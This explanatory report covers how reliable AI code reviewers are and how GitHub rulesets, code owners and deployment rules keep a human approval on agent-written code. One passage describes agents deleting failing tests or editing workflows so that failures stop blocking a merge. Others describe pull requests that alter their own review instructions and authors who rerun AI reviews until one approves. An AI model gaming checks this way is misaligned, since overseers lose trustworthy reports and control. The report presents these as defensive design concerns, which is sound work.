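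The experiment is weaker evidence about approving changes, because the reviewer rewrote the program and never approved or rejected it. The reviewer may have ignored the draft and solved the problem from scratch, in which case the result measures how well it writes code. Codex might also have approved some of the 13 working programs that it broke if Xiang and colleagues had asked it only for a verdict. One of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program. The 13 broken programs do support having an AI reviewer report faults and leave the code alone.

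### When an AI reviewer has to approve or reject

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) for a verdict on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed SWE-bench's original tests, but stricter tests and a check of the results identified 55 as wrong. Each model reviewed every change in a fresh context at low, medium and high effort, and could read the rest of Django's code and run its own tests.

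Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Opus accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, while Haiku accepted 78% and 51%. These reviewers look much worse than the AUROC of 0.99 suggests, largely because the faults were harder to see. These wrong changes had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, which the ones in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues failed. A team that already runs tests before review mostly needs its reviewer to catch faults that the tests miss.

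Across all nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Suppose the shop's agents submit 600 changes that pass its tests, and 100 of them are wrong, which is about the proportion among passing Django changes in the benchmark's data. At those average rates, an AI reviewer would reject 84 changes, about half of them correct, and approve 516, of which 59 would be faulty. The review would reduce the share of merged changes that are faulty from 17% to 11%. That is a useful reduction for a review that cost about nine cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku, but it is far too small to make a second check unnecessary.

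The reviewers may deserve a somewhat better score, because Shen and colleagues concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original issue may not have required what the failing test checked. A reviewer that accepted such a change may have read the issue correctly. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that sends every change through an AI review, but that commercial interest is unlikely to have led them to report that AI review misses so much. The changes came from many different agents, so the experiment does not show whether a model is more lenient towards its own work.

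### Why two models miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss about 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 36%. Song's first run makes it possible to check whether the misses were unrelated:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Fresh-context Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

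Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They both missed the same 65, whereas about 54 would be expected if their misses were independent (150 × (94/150) × (86/150)). GPT-5.4 missed 57% of the errors overall, but 69% of those that Claude missed. The 69% matters more to Ruth, because a second reviewer is useful to her only for the faults that the first one misses.

The 11 extra errors may reflect a blind spot that the models share from training, or some of them may be hard for any reviewer, including a person. Either way, multiplying the two miss rates would make the pair look safer than it is.

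Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found stronger evidence that models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

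A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the writer's will approve a wrong answer whenever it has made the same error. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marking model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

Changing companies removes only a little of this overlap. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on HELM, and 7 points more often on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. A more accurate reviewer makes fewer mistakes,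 but a larger share of them may match the writer's. These percentages may not carry over to code review, because code can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

A majority vote among several AI reviewers can still let a fault through, because it can overrule the only one that noticed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. If the shop uses several AI reviewers, a person should look at every objection, even if only one of them raises it, although this will mean more false alarms.

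Some faults are invisible to every model because the fact needed to recognize them is not in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which AI reviewers looked for violations of specialist business rules. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the rule's obscurity and the reviewer's model family. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five reviews flagged the order of the data instead and marked the function as correct. The reviewers caught some violations because a comment in the code stated the rule. The "Gift5K" fault also depends on a fact missing from the code. A second model would be no more likely than the first to catch it unless a record of what the marketing department had issued was available to it.

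### How often AI products review their own work

On GitHub, most AI review of AI-written code comes from the product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests in public repositories between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI product had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with 4,773 counted in both groups because they received both kinds of review.

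The pattern varies widely by product. Among Copilot's pull requests that received an AI review, 95.7% of the reviews counted by product came from Copilot. The figure was 54.1% for Codex and 0.5% for Claude Code. Copilot accounts for 166,442 of the 208,145 same-product cases, so the overall total mostly reflects how people use one company's tools. Li and colleagues had already found in mid-2025 that Copilot's reviewer wrote 91.0% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests in popular repositories.

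When one product both writes and reviews a change, different models may have done the two jobs, because a product can run several models. Different products can also run the same model. Public records rarely show which model did the work, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could count only products, and only where an agent had left a recognisable signature or account name.

The records don't show whether these reviews caught any defects. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. This is weak evidence that it reviews its own work more strictly, because much of the difference came from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and the two groups may have differed in size, language and project. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not look at human reviews, so a person may have read many of the 208,145 as well.

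### Which reviewer to choose

The results support running any AI review in a new session, separate from the one that wrote the code. This costs Ruth almost nothing and removes a bias that Khullar and colleagues measured clearly, although Song found no significant increase in the number of faults caught. If she can afford two AI reviews, she should get the second from a different model that is at least as capable as the one that wrote the code. Song's mixed pair did better than two reviews by the model that wrote the code, and the experiments give no reason to choose a weaker model just because another company made it.

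She should then have someone spend a few minutes on each of the reviewer's objections, since about half would be right at the rates Shen and colleagues measured. Its approval is weak evidence that a change is correct, because it also approves about half of the changes with subtle faults.

The shop could also test reviewers on faults from its own history, but a small test can easily mislead. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, compared review methods on eight planted faults, with three runs each. Two methods used identical prompts in the first round, yet one found the fault in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20, which shows how much results can vary by chance. One apparent improvement was significant when Kwon treated the 24 runs as independent, but not after allowing for repeated runs on the same eight faults. A team should therefore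 collect more faults before running more repetitions. Kwon estimates that settling such a comparison would take 12 to 25 faults.

None of these experiments compares the AI reviewers with a person, so they can't show whether Daniel would find more than the 57% that Song's best pair found. The reasons to include him are that he may know things about the shop that nobody has written down, he can refuse Ruth, and he is the only one of her four options who can be a trusted person under SLSA. Ruth could run the AI review first and give Daniel its objections along with the change, making clear that he still needs to read the change himself if the AI finds no problems.

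The experiments also don't test a reviewer under the author's control. The researchers wrote the review instructions, and no author was trying to get a bad change approved. Ruth might get one approved just by rerunning the review. If a reviewer had a 45% chance of accepting a particular bad change each time, and its verdicts were independent across runs, she would have an 83% chance of getting an approval within three attempts.

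## Setting the rules on the default branch

Even with a good reviewer, Ruth doesn't have to wait for the review unless GitHub enforces it. GitHub keeps the rules for a branch in a ruleset, which an administrator creates in the repository's settings. In GitHub's steps for automatic review, the administrator sets the ruleset to "Active" and points it at the default branch. The administrator then selects the individual rules. GitHub's older system, classic branch protection, has many of the same rules, but Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, notes that classic protection cannot directly require a number of approvals from a particular team. A new setup should therefore use a ruleset.

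### Blocking direct and forced pushes

If a developer or agent pushes commits straight to the default branch, nobody has a chance to review them in a pull request. GitHub's "Require a pull request before merging" rule prevents this. A second rule, "Block force pushes", blocks pushes that replace the branch's existing history, which could silently remove a fix that Daniel had approved.

The pull request rule mainly disrupts programs that write directly to the branch. Honeydew, a software vendor, warns customers that turning on the rule stops direct pushes for all their workspaces, even if they wanted it for only one. At the shop, a script that records each new version number on the default branch would fail. The script should open a pull request instead. Exempting it from the rule would be quick, but would let anyone who can edit the script write to the default branch.

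### Requiring an approval

The pull request rule also sets the number of required approvals. If it is set to zero, every change is still recorded in a pull request, but its author can merge it alone. Requiring one approval means somebody else has to agree, and each further approval requires another person to read the change.

agentteamland, a small project with one active maintainer, requires no approvals because it expects that requiring one would hold up each change for 24 hours. It plans to require one if a second maintainer joins. This is a sensible choice for a project that has no second person, and more honest than having the maintainer approve his own work from another account.

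A team can also limit the requirement to certain files. Phalanx's *GitHub CODEOWNERS* describes a repository where a change needs an approval only if it touches a file with a named owner. This saves reviewers a lot of reading, but any file the team forgets to list is unprotected. The shop requires one approval for every change.

Requiring more approvals makes sense when several people may have shaped the request. Developers can start Copilot from a Microsoft Teams conversation. Everyone in the conversation can add context, but only people with write access can make Copilot change code. According to Digital Magazin's *GitHub: Dritte Freigabe für Copilot-PRs aus Teams*, administrators can require one extra approval for the resulting pull requests, so a repository that normally requires two would require three.

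The shop should also decide who can overrule a reviewer. Once the pull request rule is on, Daniel's request for changes blocks the merge until he approves or someone dismisses his review. Anyone with write access could previously dismiss a review, as the newsletter Main Branch points out, but a ruleset can now name the people allowed to. The shop needs to name at least two people, or a reviewer's holiday could hold up a change for a fortnight.

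### Giving each agent a limited account

Each agent should push its commits under its own account or app. This keeps the agent's work separate from Ruth's in the record and lets the shop withdraw the agent's access without locking her out. Devin's pull requests should still open in the name of the person who started the session, so that GitHub's author rule stops that person from approving them.

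An agent needs to create branches and propose changes, but it should never be an administrator, because administrators can edit the ruleset. Its power to approve is harder to remove, because the GitHub permission that lets an app open a pull request also lets it submit a review. The shop can turn off approvals by GitHub Actions with the setting described earlier. For other apps, it can require an approval from a named team of people, an option that GitHub (2025) added to rulesets in November 2025. If an agent uses an ordinary user account, the shop can give it read access only and have it work from a fork, which is its own copy of the repository. The agent's approvals then won't count, because GitHub counts only those from accounts with write access.

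Separate accounts take some work to manage, and an ordinary user account may need a paid licence.

The shop should also control what runs automatically when an agent pushes code. The shop's tests run in GitHub Actions workflows, some of which can read passwords and other secrets. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and runs workflows on its changes only after a person approves them. Administrators can turn off this approval step to get test results sooner, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. The step is worth keeping if the workflows can reach anything valuable, and the approver should check for edits to the workflow files before letting them run.

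### Tying approval to the final version

Suppose Daniel approves Copilot's discount-code fix, Copilot pushes another commit, and Ruth merges. Without further settings, Daniel's approval still counts, although he never saw the last commit. The setting "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed" cancels his approval.

A second setting, "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push", requires approval from someone other than the person who pushed last. In the two-person shop described earlier, Daniel's approval counted when Ruth assigned an issue to Copilot and he added a commit. With this setting on, his approval is no longer enough if his commit was the last, and Ruth's does not count because she requested the change, so a third person has to review it. The sample configuration in *Code Review*, an online guide, turns on both settings and requires two approvals.

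The second setting applies only to the last push. If Copilot pushes after Daniel does, Daniel can approve a change he partly wrote. GitLab can prevent this directly by barring anyone who added a commit from approving the change. On GitHub, the shop would have to require two approvals, so that at least one comes from someone other than Daniel.

These settings lead to repeated reviews, since even a corrected typo sends the pull request back to a reviewer. When a pull request changes owned files, Phalanx requires a new approval after any later edit, even one to a file without an owner. The shop can avoid some of these repeats by asking for Daniel's review only when the agent has finished and the tests pass. GitHub also recommends sending comments to Copilot in batches, which should mean fewer pushes and fewer cancelled approvals.

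### Naming owners for sensitive files

Some files control how the shop reviews and tests every later change. An agent that cannot get its tests to pass may delete a test, or edit the workflow so that a failure no longer stops the merge. GitHub's May 2026 guide to reviewing agents' work lists both as warning signs, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese news report. A reviewer who is thinking about discount codes may not notice one altered line in a workflow file.

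A code owner is a person or team whose approval GitHub requires for changes to particular files. The shop lists the files and their owners in a file called CODEOWNERS and turns on "Require review from Code Owners". If Amira and Piotr, two other developers, form a platform team, the list could look like this:

```
/.github/            @shop/platform
AGENTS.md            @shop/platform
CLAUDE.md            @shop/platform
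GEMINI.md            @shop/platform
REVIEW.md            @shop/platform
package.json         @shop/platform
package-lock.json    @shop/platform
/checkout/refunds/   @shop/platform
```

The first line covers the workflows, Copilot's instructions and the CODEOWNERS file itself, provided the shop keeps it in that folder. The next four lines cover instructions for agents. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot's reviewer reads all of these files from the branch that contains the proposed change. Developers can therefore test new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can also change the instructions for its own review. The code-owner rule closes this gap by requiring Amira or Piotr to approve any pull request that edits those files. If the author removed the edit after Copilot's review, the new commit would cancel Copilot's approval.

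CODEOWNERS is safer because GitHub reads it from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request that edits the file cannot remove its own required reviewers. Google Cloud's *Manage pull request approvals with CODEOWNERS* describes the same rule for Google's hosting service.

Each entry should name at least two people, since an owner cannot approve her own pull request. Owners need write access, and approval from any one of them is enough, so adding a security team to the refunds line would let either team approve alone. If the shop wants both teams to approve, it can use the newer ruleset option, which requires a set number of approvals from each named team for chosen files.

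This step is most burdensome in a small team, because Amira and Piotr become a bottleneck for routine updates to outside software. Extra CODEOWNERS, a tool still in development, would let a trusted app approve such updates in an owner's place, whereas GitHub's own rule requires approval from a person or a team. Its developers warn that it is not ready for real use. Until a tool like it is ready, the shop can treat code ownership as a requirement for human approval, as long as it keeps agents' accounts out of the platform team.

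### Limiting exemptions and planning for emergencies

A ruleset has a bypass list, to which an administrator can add roles, teams, apps and now individual users who may ignore the rules. Naming individuals is safer than naming a role, because an exemption for all administrators also covers any the shop appoints later. Under classic branch protection, administrators are exempt unless the shop selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Administrators can still edit the rules in either system.

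The shop needs some exemption. If payments fail at two in the morning and only one developer is awake, waiting for an approval could cost a night's sales. Lena, the fifth developer, administers the repository, so exempting her gives her little power she doesn't already have. The bypass list can limit her exemption to pull requests, so an emergency fix still leaves a description and a list of changed lines.

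The shop should write down the procedure before anyone needs it:

1. Lena tries to reach a second developer, who may need only five minutes to read a small fix.
2. If nobody answers, she opens a pull request, explains the emergency in it and merges.
3. By the end of the next working day, someone who had no part in the fix reviews it.
4. If that person objects, the shop reverses or corrects the fix through an ordinary pull request.

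A later review limits how long a fault from a bad fix lasts and makes misuse of the exemption visible, but it cannot undo the harm the fix did overnight. Without an agreed route, people are likely to share an administrator's password or leave a broad exemption in place permanently.

### Preventing people from approving their own deployments

A deployment puts a version of the code into service. If a workflow can deploy any branch, a developer can give customers code that never reached the default branch, and none of the rules described so far will apply to it. Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Approval Workflows* explains that GitHub lets the shop define an "environment" for its live site and set conditions on it, including reviewers who must approve each deployment. The shop should allow deployments only from the default branch, require a reviewer, and select "Prevent self-review",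 which stops whoever started a deployment from approving it.

Requiring a reviewer delays each release until a second person approves it. If the shop releases twenty times a day, it could keep the branch restriction for ordinary releases and require a reviewer only for jobs that alter customer data, which can have their own environment.

### Matching settings in GitLab and Azure DevOps

GitLab and Microsoft's Azure DevOps have similar controls under different names. The names of these controls and the plans that include them change, so a team should test each setting after selecting it.

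| Purpose | GitHub | GitLab | Azure DevOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop direct pushes | Require a pull request before merging | Protected branch with "Allowed to push and merge" set to "No one" | Any required branch policy |
| Stop forced pushes | Block force pushes | "Allowed to force push" off | Deny the "Force push" permission |
| Require approvals | Required approvals | Approval rule with a required number | Require a minimum number of reviewers |
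| Exclude the author | Automatic | Prevent approval by the merge request's creator | "Allow requestors to approve their own changes" off |
| Cancel old approvals | Dismiss stale approvals | Remove all approvals when a commit is added | Reset all approval votes when someone pushes changes |
| Exclude people who changed the code | Require approval of the most recent push | Prevent approvals by users who add commits | Prohibit the most recent pusher from approving |
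| Protect sensitive files | Require review from Code Owners | Code owner approval on the protected branch | Automatically included reviewers, set as required for chosen paths |
| Limit exemptions | Bypass list | "Allowed to push and merge" list and exceptions in approval policies | The two "Bypass policies" permissions |
| Bar self-approved deployments | Prevent self-review | "Allow pipeline triggerer to approve deployment" off | "Allow approvers to approve their own runs" off |

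GitLab projects also need the "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests" setting turned on. Otherwise, an author may be able to change who has to approve a particular merge request.

In Azure DevOps, the "requestor" is whoever opened the pull request. If an agent opens it under its own account, the rule against requestors approving their own changes does not stop the person who assigned the task from approving the result. The agent should open the pull request in that person's name, or the team should require two reviewers.

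### Deciding whether Copilot's approval counts

On 1 September 2026, GitHub let administrators count an approval from Copilot's code reviewer towards the required number. The option is off by default and in public preview. Whether or not it is on, each Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub gives administrators control at three levels:

- For an enterprise, which may contain several organisations, they can keep the option off everywhere or let each organisation decide.
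- An organisation can turn it on or off for all its repositories, turn it on for some, or leave the decision to each repository's administrators.
- A repository's administrators can turn it on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

Once the option is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule just as a teammate's does, and a new commit cancels that approval. The path limits could let Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to the checkout. A team that uses path limits should test a pull request that changes files both inside and outside the permitted paths.

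#### Copilot's approval of its own agent's work

GitHub's documentation seems to allow Copilot to approve changes written by its own agent, though it does not say so outright. The main page on Copilot code review makes no exception for these changes. On 27 August, five days before approvals became available, GitHub (2026) announced that automatic reviews of them would become full reviews. The requester rule requires approval from "another reviewer" without specifying a person. The rule against authors approving their own pull requests may not prevent this either, since the reviewer has its own account name. A team can check by turning on Copilot approvals in a spare repository and asking the agent for a trivial change.

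On that reading, the requester rule still prevents Ruth's approval from counting, but it no longer guarantees that a second person has approved. If the shop requires one approval, Ruth can assign Copilot a task, Copilot can write and approve the code, and Ruth can merge it. The shop can prevent this by keeping the option off or by requiring an approval from a named team of people.

#### The case for counting it

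The main argument is that people can't keep up. Reading the 164 agent-written pull requests mentioned earlier would take a colleague about 41 hours. In GitHub's tests, a review at Copilot's "Balanced" level had a median cost of $1.18 and took about four minutes, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). At that price, reviewing all 164 would cost about $194. GitHub estimates that Balanced catches 61% of issues and that 75% of its comments identify real issues.

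Anthropic offers a similar choice. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes a set of agents that can approve routine changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in the repository. With automatic merging turned on, a change can reach the default branch without human involvement. Anthropic runs the agents on many of its own changes and reports that the team behind Claude Code more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share of those later reversed fell by over 40%. Nobody has checked these figures independently, and the team may have improved for other reasons. The figures still suggest that faster approval need not lead to more reversals.

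Supporters can also point out that Copilot would probably catch more mistakes than a person who approves everything unread, and that the record would show more accurately what happened.

#### The case against counting it

Copilot also misses many issues. By GitHub's own estimates, it catches 57% at the "Lite" level and 67% at "Max", the most expensive level at $7.90 per review. These figures describe the issues Copilot comments on and do not show how often it approves a faulty change, which is what matters for a required approval. At Lite, four reviewers vote, so a bug that only one of them notices can go unreported.

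The approval adds even less when Copilot wrote the change. Since February 2026, Copilot's agent has run Copilot's code review on its own work and corrected it before opening the pull request, according to @IT's *「AIが書いたコードはAIにレビューさせる」 GitHub Copilot コーディングエージェントがアップデート* (2026). A second review by the same tool is likely to find few new problems.

Copilot does not review log files, SVG images or files that list dependencies, such as package.json. In June, GitHub (2026) also gave administrators a way to hide chosen paths from it. Copilot may therefore approve a pull request it has only partly read. The shop should assign code owners to the files Copilot skips and leave those files out of the paths it may approve.

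The most serious objection to Copilot as a reviewer is that the producer has too much influence over it. Ruth can request another review if she dislikes the first, and she can choose the effort level, which overrides the repository's default. She can also propose new review instructions in the same pull request, although the code-owner rule then requires a person's approval. Daniel might miss more bugs than Copilot, but Ruth cannot get his approval just by requesting more reviews. Copilot also cannot be one of the two trusted persons that SLSA requires.

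Required review is meant to stop one person from acting alone, so the shop should not let Copilot give the only approval for code that customers use. @IT reported that GitHub's guide from May recommended automated review as a filter before human review, not a replacement for it. An exception for help pages would do little harm.

The shop could still give Copilot's review weight by requiring two approvals and counting Copilot's as one of them. A change that Copilot approves would then need approval from one person other than the requester, and a change it rejects would need approval from two. Every merge would still need a human approval, but Copilot's false alarms would take up a second person's time.

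Before choosing any of these arrangements, the shop can compare Copilot's assessments with its reviewers' decisions for a few months, since the assessments appear even when the option is off. Anthropic similarly recommends starting its approval agent in observe-only mode on a single repository. The result will be uncertain unless the shop finds many faulty changes. Even if Copilot withheld approval from all 20 faulty changes found, its true rate of approving such changes could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

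### Testing the rules with six attempted merges

Suppose all five developers have write access and the shop has set up the rules above. Each pull request needs one approval, and Copilot's does not count. Copilot opens pull requests under its own account, while Devin opens them in the name of whoever started the session. Amira and Piotr own the sensitive files, and only Lena is on the bypass list.

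| | Attempt | Result | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel pushes a corrected price straight to the default branch | Blocked | Changes need a pull request |
| 2 | Ruth assigns an issue to Copilot. Copilot's reviewer rates the result ready to approve, Ruth approves it, and she tries to merge | Blocked | The requester's approval does not count, and Copilot's approvals are off |
| 3 | Ruth assigns another issue to Copilot. Daniel approves, Copilot pushes one more commit, and Ruth tries to merge | Blocked until someone approves the new version | New commits cancel approvals |
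| 4 | Ruth assigns a third issue to Copilot. Daniel pushes the last commit himself, approves and tries to merge | Blocked | Someone other than the last pusher must approve |
| 5 | Daniel has Devin change the delivery page and AGENTS.md. Ruth approves, and Daniel tries to merge | Blocked until Amira or Piotr approves | Sensitive files need an owner's approval |
| 6 | Daniel has Devin correct the wording of the delivery page. Ruth approves the final version, and Daniel merges | Allowed | One valid approval, with no later commits and no owned files |

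The shop can run all six as acceptance tests, and should do so in a spare repository with the same ruleset and Copilot settings, where a test that goes wrong will not affect customers. Lena should not perform any of them, since her exemption could let her bypass the rules. The sixth matters as much as the others, because a ruleset that blocked every merge would pass the first five.

The testers should also check why GitHub blocks each attempt. In the third attempt, the rule about the last push could block the merge even if nobody had turned on the dismissal of old approvals, so the testers should check that the pull request shows Daniel's approval as dismissed. If the second attempt merges, either Ruth's approval or Copilot's could have counted, and the pull request's list of approvals should show which.

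Lena should test two rules separately. First, she should merge a harmless change through the emergency route to confirm that it works and leaves a pull request. Then she should start a deployment and try to approve it herself. GitHub should refuse the approval.

The shop should repeat the tests whenever it edits the ruleset, adds an agent or changes how an agent opens pull requests. It should also repeat the second test when GitHub changes Copilot's approvals, which are still in preview.

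## Giving human reviewers time to read what they approve

GitHub checks who approved a change and which version they approved, but not whether they read it. Suppose Daniel has eleven pull requests waiting on a Friday afternoon. He opens one with 400 changed lines, scrolls to the bottom and clicks "Approve" forty seconds later. His approval satisfies every rule on the shop's default branch, because he has write access, had no part in producing the change and approved its final version.

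The record would look much the same if Daniel had spent forty minutes on the change and found nothing wrong. Researchers who study review from platform records can count comments and measure delays, but they also can't tell a skim from a careful reading that found no faults.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More people also submitted changes, so total volume grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only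 1.5, which left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers have a fixed amount of time for careful review and approve the extra pull requests without it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number with a written human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed from 11 to about 99.

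The company's usual measures showed little effect. Merge rates stayed roughly flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. These results are somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that a merge rate means little once approval has become easier, and that reversals don't capture undiscovered defects or hard-to-maintain code. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage. The review figures are also simple trends at one company with unlimited AI budgets, so they can't establish why people commented on a smaller share of changes.

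When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. But AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end, so the overall decline in review still affected AI-written code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while human review comments per line fell.

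### How often people review agent-written changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, using a collection that Li and colleagues had compiled. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and 16% showed some human participation.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had approved it. Within the same projects, human participation was almost identical, at 30.1% for agent-written pull requests and 30.8% for human-written ones. The low overall figure may therefore reflect the projects where agents work more than reluctance to read what agents write. The figure also depends on how review is defined. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) also covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests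 and counts 7,408 of them, or 22%, as having reviewer feedback.

About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests told an agent to do something, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Some of those commenters may have dictated a design, which would make them co-producers of the change.

More recently, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The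 second comparison is the relevant one for a team that doesn't let requesters approve the changes they asked for.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source work produced by people and AI together, 79.0% of merged pull requests had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Those from people with little ownership of the code were merged faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The reverse would be better, since newcomers know least about what a change might break.

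Another much-cited result is only weak evidence that people read AI-written code more closely. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, and found 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-written code. The baseline was 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and the agent's own replies count as rounds. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, and the reviewer spent several turns establishing that it couldn't.

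The result could also hold if many pull requests received no comments, because the data include a conversation only if somebody commented. Studies that count comments per pull request disagree. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the work of four out of five agents drew more comments on average than human work, while Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent-written changes.

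### What reviewers want to see before approving

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. The share who would block approval if they still had doubts was 19.4% for human-written pull requests and 43.9% for AI-written ones. The share who would pause a review because nobody clearly owned the code was 29.3% for AI-written pull requests, twice the share for human-written ones.

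They also wanted different evidence for AI-written changes. 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes, and fewer were satisfied by test coverage. This makes sense when the same agent may have written both the code and the tests. If its code is based on the assumption that discount codes never differ only in capital letters, its tests will be too. A reviewer who works through what happens to "Gift5K" and "gift5k" doesn't depend on those tests.

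*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that appears to use the same survey, covers what makes an AI-written pull request worth a reviewer's time. Respondents looked for a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests, a contributor who answers questions, and a named person to maintain the code after the merge. If the contributor leaves these out, the reviewer has to supply them.

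These are self-reports, and reviewers may act differently when they have many pull requests waiting. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, labelling some revisions as human-written and others as AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that making changes simple enough to judge matters more than labelling AI-written code.

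### Anthropic's account of its own code review

Anthropic has the same problem internally and sells a product meant to relieve it. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code output per engineer had grown 200%, or tripled, in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. The company's customers reported that developers were stretched thin and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely.

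Anthropic responded with a team of AI agents that searches each new pull request for bugs, tries to confirm them and ranks them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. At launch the tool could not approve pull requests; Anthropic said approval was "still a human call". The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company used the tool to 54% with it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, links the increase to growing confidence in the agents' findings. Many of the additional comments therefore probably came from agents, so the increase doesn't mean that people were reading more.

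Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

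The estimate is a good reason to add an automated reviewer, because it concerns bugs that got past the company's existing checks. It doesn't justify removing human reviewers, because a study of escaped bugs leaves out every bug that people caught, and the automated reviewer might have missed many of those. The figure also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that objected to every change would have "caught" all the bugs. Finally, a warning prevents an incident only if someone acts on it, and an analysis after the fact depends on the assumption that someone would have.

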